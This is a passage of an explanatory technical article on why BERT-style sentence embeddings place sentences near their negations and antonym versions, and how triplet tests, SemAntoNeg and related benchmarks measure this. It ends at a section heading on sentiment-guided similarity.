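# How BERT-style sentence embeddings fail on negation and sentiment polarity, and how the failures are measured

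## Sentence embeddings, and what should happen when a sentence is negated

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Widely used networks give "I love pineapple on pizza" and "I hate pineapple on pizza" nearly the same vector, although the sentences express opposite opinions. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, treat the pair as typical of these networks, which group texts well by topic but do poorly at separating opposite views on the same topic.

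Embeddings are widely used to search and cluster documents and to remove duplicates. Systems that look up documents before a large language model answers also usually find them by comparing embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as one reason why the smaller networks that produce embeddings still matter. Another is that these networks tend to outperform large language models at classifying texts when some labelled examples are available.

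### From tokens to a sentence vector

BERT-style networks are encoders, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. "Bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and "loan". The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). It has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The smaller version has 12 layers and outputs 768 numbers per token; the larger has 24 layers and outputs 1,024.

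Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to fill in blanks. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. For "She put the milk back in the ___", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the original token. A network trained this way is called a masked language model. They also trained BERT to decide whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task trains the network to give similar sentences similar vectors.

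BERT also returns one vector per token, so a sentence of nine tokens produces nine vectors. Pooling reduces them to one, usually by averaging them or by taking only the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that the special token's vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence without fine-tuning (further training on a labelled task).

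Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested raw BERT vectors on seven datasets of sentence pairs. They compared the similarity of each pair's vectors with human ratings, using a rank correlation on which 100 means that both put the pairs in the same order. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, and the special token's vector scored 29.19. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, did better, at 61.32.

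BERT does far better when it processes both sentences together and outputs a score for the pair. A model that works this way is called a cross-encoder, and it is slow. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, it must run almost 50 million times, which Reimers and Gurevych put at 65 hours on one graphics processor. A bi-encoder embeds each sentence separately and then compares the vectors, which cuts the job to about five seconds. Sentence-BERT is a bi-encoder. Reimers and Gurevych ran two copies of BERT with shared weights, one per sentence, averaged the token vectors, and trained the model on pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. This raised the average correlation to 74.89. However, because the model reduces each sentence to a single vector before comparing them, it can no longer compare the sentences word by word.

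Many later encoders rely on contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, use a standard form of it. The trainer takes a batch of N matching pairs. If hᵢ is the vector of the i-th sentence and hᵢ⁺ that of its match, the quantity to minimise is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

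where the sum runs over all N matches in the batch, "sim" is the cosine similarity, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between similarities. The loss is low when a sentence lies much closer to its own match than to everyone else's. Those other texts come from the batch at random and mostly concern other subjects, so the network can often pick out the match by topic alone. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried adding, for each sentence, one that contradicts it. This is a hard negative: a wrong match that looks right on the surface. It raised their score on a standard similarity benchmark from 84.9 to 86.2.

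### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

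Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the first mostly about subject and the second about whether the speaker approves. These vectors are invented:

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| I love pineapple on pizza | (4, 1) | 1 |
| I hate pineapple on pizza | (4, −1) | 0.88 |
| Pineapple is my favourite topping | (2, 2) | 0.86 |

For the second row, the products are 4 × 4 = 16 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to 15. Both vectors have length √17, so the cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88. The first sentence is therefore closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase. The second number alone still classifies all three sentences correctly, since it is positive for the two that favor pineapple and negative for the one against it. The vector does encode the opinion, but the shared subject contributes much more to the cosine. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers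 and rarely encode opinion in just one of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

Real encoders produce such orderings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence in which research grants "may be available" with a near-copy in which they "may very well be available". SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, gives the pair a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises it to 0.98.

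A single cosine means little without a comparison, because different encoders' scores fall in different ranges. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) examined sentence pairs that people had rated as almost wholly dissimilar. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.9 between a sentence and its negation therefore does not prove a fault by itself. It must be compared with the cosine the same encoder gives the sentence and a paraphrase.

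### Negation, antonyms, sentiment and stance

A negation cue is the word or affix that negates, such as "not", "never" or the "un-" of "unhappy". Its scope is the part of the sentence that it negates. "She did not resign because of the scandal" has two readings. If the scope includes "resign", she stayed, and if it includes only the reason, she resigned for another reason. An encoder given only this sentence must give both readings the same vector.

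Antonyms are words of opposite meaning, such as "guilty" and "innocent". Swapping one for the other reverses a claim without a negation word, and adding "not" as well restores the original meaning. *NLP-Driven Approaches to Measuring Online Polarization and Radicalization* (Ghafouri, 2024) gives "I am not guilty" and "I am innocent" as a pair whose shared meaning embeddings often miss. Negating a word doesn't always give the meaning of its antonym, since soup that is not hot isn't necessarily cold.

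Grammatical polarity is whether a sentence affirms or denies something. Sentiment polarity is whether it is favourable or unfavourable. "The food was not bad" is grammatically negative but favourable in sentiment. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) define stance as being in favour of or against a given target, and note that a person can express the same stance in positive or negative language. For example, an opponent of the death penalty may write warmly about mercy. In the test data of *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), 80% of the texts in favour of something had more positive than negative words, but only 41% of the texts against had more negative than positive ones. An encoder that picked up every favourable and unfavourable word would still get many stances wrong.

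### Inference and similarity as tasks

Two tasks supply most of the data for training and testing sentence encoders, and they treat negation differently.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. According to Gao and colleagues, annotators for such datasets see one sentence and write one that is definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. For "I love pineapple on pizza", the three could be "I like some fruit on pizza", "I order pizza every week" and "I hate pineapple on pizza". The last reverses the original sentence, so the pair is labelled a contradiction.

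Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the task of matching human ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning. The ratings run from 0 to 5, and a model's score is the correlation between its similarities and the ratings. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) defines 5 as complete equivalence, 3 as rough equivalence with some important information different or missing, 1 as no equivalence but the same topic, and 0 as complete dissimilarity. The scale has no rating for contradiction. The two pizza sentences could reasonably get a 1, as different claims on one topic, or a 3, as the same statement with one important detail changed. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017) concludes that a single similarity score leaves out negation, and that STS and entailment complement each other.

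### What the right answer is

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that the trouble lies in the notion of similarity. Two sentences can be alike in one respect and unlike in another, and a rater who has to give a single number weighs the respects privately:

similarity(s₁, s₂) = Σᵢ wᵢ · simᵢ(s₁, s₂), with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Each simᵢ is the similarity in one respect, and each wᵢ is the weight the rater gives that respect. In their data, two captions about women playing tennis score 5 for the sport and 1 for the number of people. Suppose the pizza sentences score 5 for subject and 1 for opinion. Two raters can then disagree without either being mistaken. One who puts three quarters of the weight on subject gives the pair a 4, and one who puts three quarters on opinion gives it a 2.

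As of 2023, telling encoders which aspect of two sentences to compare was not enough to fix this problem. Deshpande and colleagues trained models on sentence pairs with that aspect specified, and SimCSE reached a correlation of only 47.5, compared with 88.09 on ordinary STS.

The right weights depend on the use. Cao's example sentences, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", share their topic and almost all their syntax, but they cannot both be true of the same horse. A tool that sorts a newspaper archive by topic should put them together, because an encoder that placed them far apart would split debates across the archive. For opinion research, this closeness is a defect. Ghafouri describes a researcher who clusters tweets about abortion, hoping to separate the two camps, and gets a single cluster containing both. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026)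 defines a search task in which an argument that addresses the requested claim but takes the opposite stance counts as a hard negative, a wrong result.

A wrong result can have serious consequences when software uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tests a check of this kind that raised an alarm only below a cosine of 0.60. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug", and the altered version began "Administer the study drug". The pair scored 0.9608 and passed, which is clearly an error for a check meant to detect changes in meaning. Frias used small sets of examples and one deployed system, so the rate of such errors elsewhere is unknown.

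Fact-checking needs both kinds of behaviour, one after the other. The system must first retrieve texts that deny a claim as well as texts that support it, and closeness by topic helps. It must then tell the denials from the support, where that closeness is useless or worse. Whether a high cosine between a sentence and its negation is a failure therefore depends on the use, and it may be what the user wants. But when the score is meant to measure similarity of meaning, it is harder to excuse a negation that scores above a true paraphrase.

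### What the tests examine

Researchers have tested BERT and related models on negation in three settings, and the results are easy to confuse because the same model name appears in all three.

Some tests measure distances between sentence vectors, for instance to check whether a sentence lies closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. These tests suit search, clustering, deduplication and other applications that rely on cosine similarity. Other tests check whether the encoder fills the blank differently in "A trout is a ___" and "A trout is not a ___". They suit questions about what the network learned from blank-filling training, and they are directly relevant to applications in which the encoder itself supplies words. Tests in a third group use an encoder fine-tuned as a classifier, say for sentiment or NLI, and examine its decisions on negated inputs. These are the right tests for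 someone who plans to deploy such a classifier.

If a fine-tuned BERT classifier handles "not" correctly, that is only weak evidence about the distances between vectors from the encoder before fine-tuning. On the same similarity benchmark, fine-tuned BERT scored 85.8 in the experiments of Devlin and colleagues, while the averaged vectors of BERT without fine-tuning scored 46.35 in those of Reimers and Gurevych. The fine-tuned model differed in that training had adjusted every weight in the network and the model processed both sentences together.

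The inference also fails in the other direction. In the two-number example above, cosine similarity ranked the opposite first, yet a classifier that learned to use only the second number would make no errors. Blank-filling tests are even less directly related to distances, because the model predicts the missing word from the vector at the blank, without pooling. An encoder could change its prediction after "not", yet averaging its token vectors could still place a sentence next to its negation because the two share nearly all their words.

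## Ranking a paraphrase against a negated or antonym version

The triplet test is the most direct test of distances between sentence vectors. It uses an original sentence, a paraphrase and a version with the opposite meaning. An encoder passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the opposite. Some encoders get almost every triplet wrong and others get more than nine in ten right, but the result also depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the sentences.

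### The procedure

A triplet test usually goes as follows:

1. Choose original sentences that make a claim, such as "The horse is white".
2. Find or write a paraphrase of each, and have people check that the meaning is the same.
3. Write the opposite of each original, by adding or removing "not" or by swapping a word for its antonym.
4. Embed all the sentences with the same encoder and the same pooling.
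5. For each triplet, compute the cosine between original and paraphrase and the cosine between original and opposite.
6. Count the triplets in which the paraphrase has the higher cosine, and compare that share with chance.

If oᵢ, pᵢ and nᵢ are the vectors of the i-th original, paraphrase and opposite, the score over N triplets is

accuracy = (number of i for which cos(oᵢ, pᵢ) > cos(oᵢ, nᵢ)) / N

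Chance is 50% with one paraphrase and one opposite. Some tests offer two wrong candidates, which lowers chance to 33.3%.

The score depends on a ranking because the same raw cosine can mean different things in different encoders. The E5 encoders give even unrelated sentences cosines between 0.6 and 1, and Bloom, a large language model, is a more extreme case. *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested sentence vectors from Bloom and other models. To make encoders comparable on some of its tests, it multiplied each encoder's cosines by one minus that encoder's average cosine for random pairs. After this adjustment, sentences that differed by one synonym still scored 0.84 to 0.91 with Sentence-BERT, but Bloom's scores fell to 0.005, which implies that its random pairs had averaged about 0.99. A raw cosine of 0.98 from Bloom would therefore suggest that two sentences were unusually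 different.

Older models show the same problem. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared six pre-BERT methods in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*. All six gave negated pairs and antonym pairs a higher average similarity than highly similar sentences. The size of the gap varied. One method gave negated pairs an average cosine of 0.936 and highly similar pairs 0.568, while another gave them 0.979 and 0.971. The samples were tiny (11 similar pairs, 13 negated and 7 with antonyms), so Blagec and colleagues ran no significance test.

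Ranking within one encoder avoids the problem of cosine ranges differing between encoders, because shifting or stretching all of an encoder's cosines doesn't change their order. But ranking ignores the margin, so a paraphrase that scores 0.001 above the negated or antonym version counts as much as one that scores 0.3 above it. The margin matters to anyone who plans to use a fixed cutoff.

### Simple negations

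Cao illustrates the test with a headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". A standard STS dataset pairs it with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and human raters gave the pair 0.96 on a scale that Cao converted to run from 0 to 1. Cao added a negated version of the first headline and embedded the three sentences with nine encoders. Five of them gave these cosines:

| Encoder | Original and paraphrase | Original and negation |
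|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders placed the headline closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, and multilingual-e5 scored the two equally to two decimal places. The table also shows a problem with comparing raw cosines across encoders, since gte-base gives the negation 0.94, the same score e5-base gives the paraphrase.

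This example has two weaknesses. "May" softens both the claim and its denial, since something that may help may also not help. The paraphrase is also loose, because "study" and "DNA" don't mean the same thing. One headline proves little either way, so Cao repeated the comparison over a whole dataset.

Cao sorted the dataset's sentence pairs into five bands by human similarity rating. A program then negated the first sentence of each pair by adding or removing a negation word at the verb. Cao tested ten encoders, including eight recent "universal" models designed to serve many tasks and two older models from the Sentence-BERT library. In the lowest band, where raters had found the paired sentences almost wholly dissimilar, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases on average. In the fourth band this happened in 51.57% of cases. In the top band,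 where the partner was a true paraphrase, the universal models placed the negation closer in 22.75% of cases.

Only the top band shows a clear error, because raters found its pairs equivalent or nearly so, which leaves no good reason to rank the negation first. In the lowest band, the partner is usually about something else, while a negation at least keeps the subject. An encoder makes no mistake when it places "The horse is white" closer to "The horse is not white" than to a sentence about share prices, and a perfect encoder might also score close to 99%. In the fourth band, the pairs are roughly equivalent but differ in some detail, and whether a reversal is worse than a missing detail depends on the use. Cao concludes from the near-even split that the encoders treat a negation as roughly similar in meaning to the original.

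Of the ten individual encoders, mxbai-embed-large-v1 scored highest on these near-equivalent pairs, at 83.64%, and the older all-mpnet-base-v2 scored lowest, at 71.45%. Chance is 50%, so all ten usually handle a plain "not" correctly when the alternative is a close paraphrase. But the best encoder still fails on about one triplet in six, and the worst on more than one in four.

A user could not have predicted this from the usual benchmark score, which is the correlation with human similarity ratings. All ten encoders scored between 84 and 89. The scores for all-mpnet-base-v2 and e5-large-v2 were almost identical, at 86.37 and 86.26, but e5-large-v2 ranked 76.73% of the triplets correctly, five percentage points more than all-mpnet-base-v2.

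### SemAntoNeg

When a paraphrase keeps most of the original's words, an encoder can rank it first without accounting for the negation. *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduces SemAntoNeg, a test that removes this shortcut by making the correct answer always worded less like the original than the wrong answers are.

They started with 1.5 million pairs from a paraphrase corpus of subtitles and kept those in which exactly one sentence contained a negation. Further filtering left 1,317 sentences that contained both "not" and an adjective. They turned each into three new sentences: one with an antonym in place of the adjective, one without "not", and one with both changes. The antonyms came from WordNet, a lexical database of English. After correcting the grammar by hand and discarding false opposites such as "hungry" and "thirsty", they had 788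 sets of four sentences. Each sentence in a set serves once as the original, with the other three as candidates, which gives 3,152 test items.

For "I'm guilty", the candidates are:

| Candidate | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I'm not guilty | adds "not" | opposite |
| I'm innocent | swaps the adjective | opposite |
| I'm not innocent | does both | same |

Vahtola and colleagues ran 114 public encoders on the test. The most downloaded one in the Sentence-BERT library, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, chose the right candidate in 1.9% of items. The popular all-mpnet-base-v2 got 31.9%. The best encoder, a version of RoBERTa (a retrained relative of BERT) fine-tuned on natural language inference, got 93.6%.

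A random guesser would get a third of the items right, or about 1,050. The most downloaded encoder got about 60 right. Ignorance of negation alone cannot explain this result, because an encoder whose distances were unrelated to the right answer would also score about a third. An encoder can score far below that only if its distances systematically favor wrong answers.

Each wrong candidate differs from the original by one change and the right candidate by two, so an encoder that ranked candidates purely by shared words would get every item wrong. Several encoders trained for search scored 0.0%. Vahtola and colleagues found that the four paraphrase-trained encoders that scored below chance mostly chose the candidate that differed only by "not", which directly contradicts the original.

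An encoder can score near chance, 33.3%, without guessing. The encoder all-roberta-large-v1 scored 35.4%, but Vahtola and colleagues found that it too tended to choose the candidate with the most shared words. It got some items right and failed systematically on others, and the total happened to be close to a third.

Cao later ran SemAntoNeg on newer encoders, including three that use a large language model as their base. The table combines the two sets of results:

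| Encoder | Type | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | general-purpose | 1.9% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | general-purpose | 31.9% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | universal | 47.12% | Cao |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | based on a large language model | 55.03% | Cao |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | based on a large language model | 58.52% | Cao |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | universal | 65.80% | Cao |
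| multilingual-e5 | universal | 68.87% | Cao |
| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2 | paraphrase-trained | 79.9% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | based on a large language model | 81.78% | Cao |
| roberta-large-nli-mean-tokens | NLI-trained | 93.6% | Vahtola and colleagues |

The newer encoders are better than the older general-purpose ones. Cao's eight universal models averaged 58.64%, compared with 33.32% for the two older models. Within a family, the larger model usually did better. Across families, size is a poor guide. SFR-Embedding-2_R and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct both use base models with about seven billion parameters and are 23 points apart, and multilingual-e5, with 560 million parameters, beats the first of them. (Cao averaged the scores of the three large models over ten random subsets of the test, so they are not exactly comparable with the rest, but the differences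 between subsets were small.)

Training data matters more. RoBERTa-large scores 93.6% after fine-tuning on NLI and 35.4% after general-purpose training. Vahtola and colleagues suggest that negation is more prominent in NLI data, while models mostly learn synonyms from paraphrase datasets. The advantage of NLI training does not extend to all paraphrase tasks, however. An NLI-trained BERT gets 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but only 75.9% on a corpus of news paraphrases, where models fine-tuned for that task exceed 90%.

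SemAntoNeg is also narrow. It contains only one pattern, "not" with an adjective, and Vahtola and colleagues concede that a simple rule-based program could solve it. It has 209 different adjectives, but "good" occurs in more than 270 of the original sentences. The test therefore gives stronger evidence when an encoder fails than when it succeeds.

### Whether "not bad" means "good"

In the answer key, "That is good" and "That is not bad" are paraphrases. This would be reasonable for "awake" and "not asleep", because a person is normally either awake or asleep. But "good" and "bad" are gradable, meaning they allow degrees, so a film can be not bad without being good.

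Hénot-Mortier's *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* describes what linguists call the inference towards the antonym, in which listeners often go beyond the literal meaning of a negated adjective. People tend to conclude from "He is not tall" that he is fairly short, but they are less inclined to conclude from "He is not short" that he is fairly tall. The same asymmetry holds for "not lucky" and "not unlucky", where theory predicts a sharper contrast because "unlucky" visibly contains a negation.

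The linguist Krifka explains the contrast by effort. A speaker who means "tall" can just say "tall", so a listener who hears the more complicated "not short" assumes that the speaker means something else, such as average height. Krifka draws on a theory in which "short" already contains a hidden negation, roughly "not tall". This makes "not tall" no more complicated than "short", so the listener has no reason to look for a different meaning. Ruytenbeek and colleagues tested the contrast on people in English and French with pairs such as "John is not tall. Paul is short too." The word "too" makes sense only if John is also short. The theory predicts that this pair sounds more natural than "John is not short. Paul is tall too."

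This affects half the items in every gradable set. When the original is "That is bad" or "That is not good", the answer key pairs "bad" with "not good", an inference people make easily. When the original is "That is good" or "That is not bad", the key pairs "good" with "not bad", which is a weaker inference.

Most of these items have a defensible answer, because the test requires only the closest of three candidates. If the original is "That is good", the paraphrase "That is not bad" may be fainter praise, but the other two candidates, "That is bad" and "That is not good", both contradict the original. Items are harder to judge when the original already contains "not". If the original is "That is not bad", the answer key marks "That is good" as right and "That is not good" as wrong. A careful reader could disagree, because "That is not bad" and "That is not good" are both true of a mediocre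 film.

None of this explains the lowest scores, because the weak encoders that Vahtola and colleagues examined mostly chose the candidate that differs from the original sentence only by "not". For "That is not bad", that candidate is "That is bad", which contradicts the original on any reading.

Doubts about the answer key matter more for the highest-scoring encoders, because most of the errors they share come from bad items. These encoders all missed the same 105 items. Of these, 70 involved "possible" and "actual", which WordNet lists as antonyms, but few English speakers would take "No, that's actual" as a paraphrase of "No, that's not possible". Another 17 treated "the same" and "the other" as opposites.

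An encoder may also score well by following too crude a rule. Hénot-Mortier found that two classifiers fine-tuned on NLI gave high probabilities to the inference from a negated adjective to its antonym, in both directions. One of them, a RoBERTa model, rated the inference from "not short" to "tall" above the inference from "not tall" to "short", the reverse of the human pattern. An encoder that treats "not" plus any adjective as equal to the antonym would get full marks on SemAntoNeg, because no candidate describes the middle of a scale. A test could expose this mistake by offering "The soup is lukewarm" as a candidate for "The soup is neither hot nor cold", with "The soup is cold" as a wrong answer.

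### Where negated adjectives lie

Hénot-Mortier also compared the vectors of adjectives and their negations, using 107 hand-made antonym pairs and the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Each vector was the average of the token vectors from the model's second-to-last layer. In BERT and GPT-2, "not tall" was closer to "short" than "not short" was to "tall", which matches the inference people make. The effects were small to medium, and RoBERTa and XLNet did not show the expected contrast.

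A larger pattern suggested the opposite. When Hénot-Mortier reduced the vectors to the two dimensions that accounted for most of the variation, the plain adjectives formed one group and the negated ones another. "Tall" was near "short", and "not tall" was near "not short". If negation had reversed the meaning in these vectors, "tall" would have been near "not short".

A short calculation indicates how much a reversal would require when a model averages its token vectors. Suppose that in "not tall" the token "not" has the vector n and "tall" has the vector t, and that "short" has the vector s. For the phrase to land exactly on "short", the average must satisfy

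(n + t) / 2 = s, and therefore n = 2s − t

The vector for "not" would have to cancel out the adjective beside it and contain the position of the antonym, so it would be different for every adjective. An encoder can in principle produce such a vector, because each token's vector depends on its neighbours, but the four models did not.

These models had not been trained as sentence encoders, and the number of tokens in each phrase affected the plots. "Not" also makes up half of a two-word phrase but only a small part of most sentences. The grouping is therefore better evidence about raw language models than about the encoders in the SemAntoNeg table.

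### Antonyms without "not"

Mahajan and colleagues made antonym swaps the subject of one of their five criteria for sentence encoders. In one of their examples, the original begins "Fewer than a dozen FBI agents" and the antonym version begins "More than a dozen FBI agents". The paraphrase speaks of "a small number of FBI agents, less than twelve". An encoder with cosine similarity "cos" meets the criterion for an original S, paraphrase P and antonym version A if

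cos(S, P) − cos(S, A) > ε

where ε is the smallest margin that a person would expect. With ε set to zero, this is the ordinary triplet test.

They applied it to thirteen encoders on three paraphrase datasets, replacing one verb or adjective in each original with an antonym from WordNet. Five encoders were older models such as Sentence-BERT and SimCSE. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, most of their differences lay between −0.3 and 0, so the antonym version was usually closer to the original than the paraphrase was. The other eight, which took their vectors from large language models including LLaMA-3, Mistral and an OpenAI embedding model, failed in a similar way. Only LLaMA-2 could partly distinguish the paraphrase from the antonym version. It was not among the best of these models on a standard set of classification tasks, which again suggests that benchmark scores predict this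 ability poorly.

Mahajan and colleagues note that a small number of their paraphrases were not true paraphrases, and an encoder is right to place those further away. An automatically chosen antonym may also not fit the word's sense in the sentence. But neither problem seems large enough to explain why most differences fell below zero for nearly every encoder.

Another of their criteria was the cosine between negated sentences and affirmative paraphrases of them. Sentence-BERT came first, with an adjusted score of 0.757. That score could reflect an understanding of negation or merely a shared subject, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with a sentence of opposite meaning.

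More recent results suggest that antonyms are harder for encoders than "not". *ALEE* (2026) is a test in many languages, built on small edits to English sentences. The edits negate the sentence, replace a word with an antonym, swap the roles of two participants, or replace a word with a more general one. No encoder was perfect, but negation was the easiest edit on all three of the test's datasets. The other three edits were close in difficulty, with no stable order.

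An instruction-tuned version of multilingual E5 scored highest on two of the datasets. LaBSE, a model trained to match sentences with their translations, was slightly ahead on the third. LaBSE had scored only 11.7% on SemAntoNeg, so a model can do well on one kind of triplet and badly on another.

### The geometry of antonym pairs

Antonyms are usually alike in everything except one property. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, apply to the same things and fit into the same sentences. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, reviews earlier attempts to find a single "opposite" direction in embeddings and concludes that it doesn't exist in any simple form. Moving along such a direction would turn any word into its antonym. One proposal in that literature is that antonyms differ in only a few dimensions, which vary from pair to pair.

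Luisto studied thousands of English words from a collection of synonym and antonym pairs, using embeddings from word2vec, GloVe, BERT and two OpenAI models. Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, and Luisto used BERT's vectors for single words before any context affects them. The cosines of antonym pairs and synonym pairs had much the same distribution, while those of randomly re-paired words had a clearly different one. Cosine similarity therefore separated related words from unrelated ones but hardly separated synonyms from antonyms.

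The difference between a pair's two vectors contained more information. Luisto subtracted one word's vector from the other's and trained classifiers to label the pair as synonyms or antonyms, with no word appearing in both the training and test data. Logistic regression, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, stayed near 50% accuracy. A small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, reached 70% with BERT's vectors and 85% with the larger OpenAI model's.

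The flat boundary fails partly because swapping the two words flips the sign of the difference between their vectors, so no single direction can mark antonyms if the order is arbitrary. The curved boundary's success is more informative because it implies that the vectors contain information separating antonyms from synonyms that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

Luisto got higher figures, up to 97%, by first projecting the differences onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The antonym and synonym pairs then formed separate bands in a swirl. The projection used the test pairs as well as the training pairs, so these figures are not comparable with those of an ordinary classifier. The swirl disappeared when Luisto changed the measure of distance and, for most of the embeddings, when he used other projection methods. These results concern single words,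 so they help to explain why an antonym swap can change a sentence's embedding so little, but they do not measure the effect on sentences.

### Holding shared words constant

The main objection to most triplet tests is that the wrong answer shares more words with the original sentence than the right answer does. Negating a sentence adds a word and keeps the rest, while paraphrasing it usually replaces many words. An encoder may fail because it ignores negation, or because it encodes the negation but gives more weight to the changed wording.

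Frias measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two together. In Frias's examples, mostly short instructions, reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases had about 0.06.

Frias scored encoders by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning gets a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. An encoder that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart scores 0.5, and one that always gives the opposite pair the higher cosine scores 0. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on two tasks with naturally worded sentences. Thirteen of the eighteen scores were exactly 0, and none was above 0.04.

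Frias then wrote four versions of each original, so that meaning and wording varied separately:

| | Keeps most words | Replaces most words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | light rewording | full paraphrase |
| Opposite meaning | reversal by a small edit | reversal in new words |

Comparing same-meaning pairs with opposite-meaning pairs inside each column holds word overlap constant. On this comparison, the scores of the same nine set-ups rose to between 0.44 and 0.815. When Frias compared only complete reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words, the two best encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90, while the weakest set-ups remained near chance. The individual scores are uncertain because each cell has ten pairs and a single annotator labelled them. The 95% interval for the best score, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.

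The better encoders thus produce embeddings that reflect the reversal, but give it too little weight when the wording favors the reversed sentence. This weakens any claim that embeddings contain no trace of negation. The failure still matters in practice, because real reversals and paraphrases tend to look like those in the unbalanced test. The triplet test remains a fair measure of the results a user will see, though it poorly measures what information the vector contains.

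Two other results suggest that word overlap doesn't fully explain the failures. In Mahajan and colleagues' tests, the encoders also failed the antonym criterion on a dataset of paraphrases with high word overlap. The second result comes from *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023), in which Chiang, Chuang and colleagues edited each of 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments in six ways, changing at most one content word each time. The edits included synonym and antonym swaps, chosen by hand, as well as a misspelling and two kinds of negation. A synonym swap and an added "not" both leave nearly every word in place, so the comparison between them is close to fair.

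They tested 60 encoders and adjusted the cosine similarities using the average for 250,000 random pairs. The results varied with the training data. Encoders trained only on questions and answers hardly reacted to negation, probably because a sentence and its negation can both answer the same question. Those trained on paraphrase collections that included NLI data reacted strongly to negation and to antonyms, apart from one very small model. Another group was trained on 1.17 billion sentence pairs of all kinds, of which 0.24% were NLI. Most encoders in this group placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a version with one synonym, even though the negation was hardly any closer in wording.

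Not every negation in the test produces a true opposite. Negating the main verb of "And that is why it is (or was) illegal" gives "And that is not why it is (or was) illegal", which rejects the reason but still implies illegality. Negating the adjective instead gives "not illegal", which reverses the meaning as the antonym "legal" does. Chiang and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of negation, and the encoders in the largest training group gave both high similarity scores.

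They deliberately set no correct similarity score for any pair, because a search engine and a paraphrase detector need different scores. They also found that some encoders reacted very differently to the six edits even though their average scores on the standard similarity benchmarks differed by less than 0.2 points.

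## Measuring sentiment and stance in sentence vectors

Negation tests change a sentence by a word or two, but people who disagree rarely reuse each other's wording. To see how encoders handle opinions, researchers test them for tone and stance on reviews, tweets and debates. A test of tone measures whether the embeddings of favourable texts are closer to each other than to those of unfavourable texts, whatever their subjects. A test of stance measures whether the embeddings of texts supporting a single claim are separate from those of texts opposing it. An encoder can pass one test and fail the other because a text's tone often doesn't match its stance.

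### Sentiment-guided Textual Similarity

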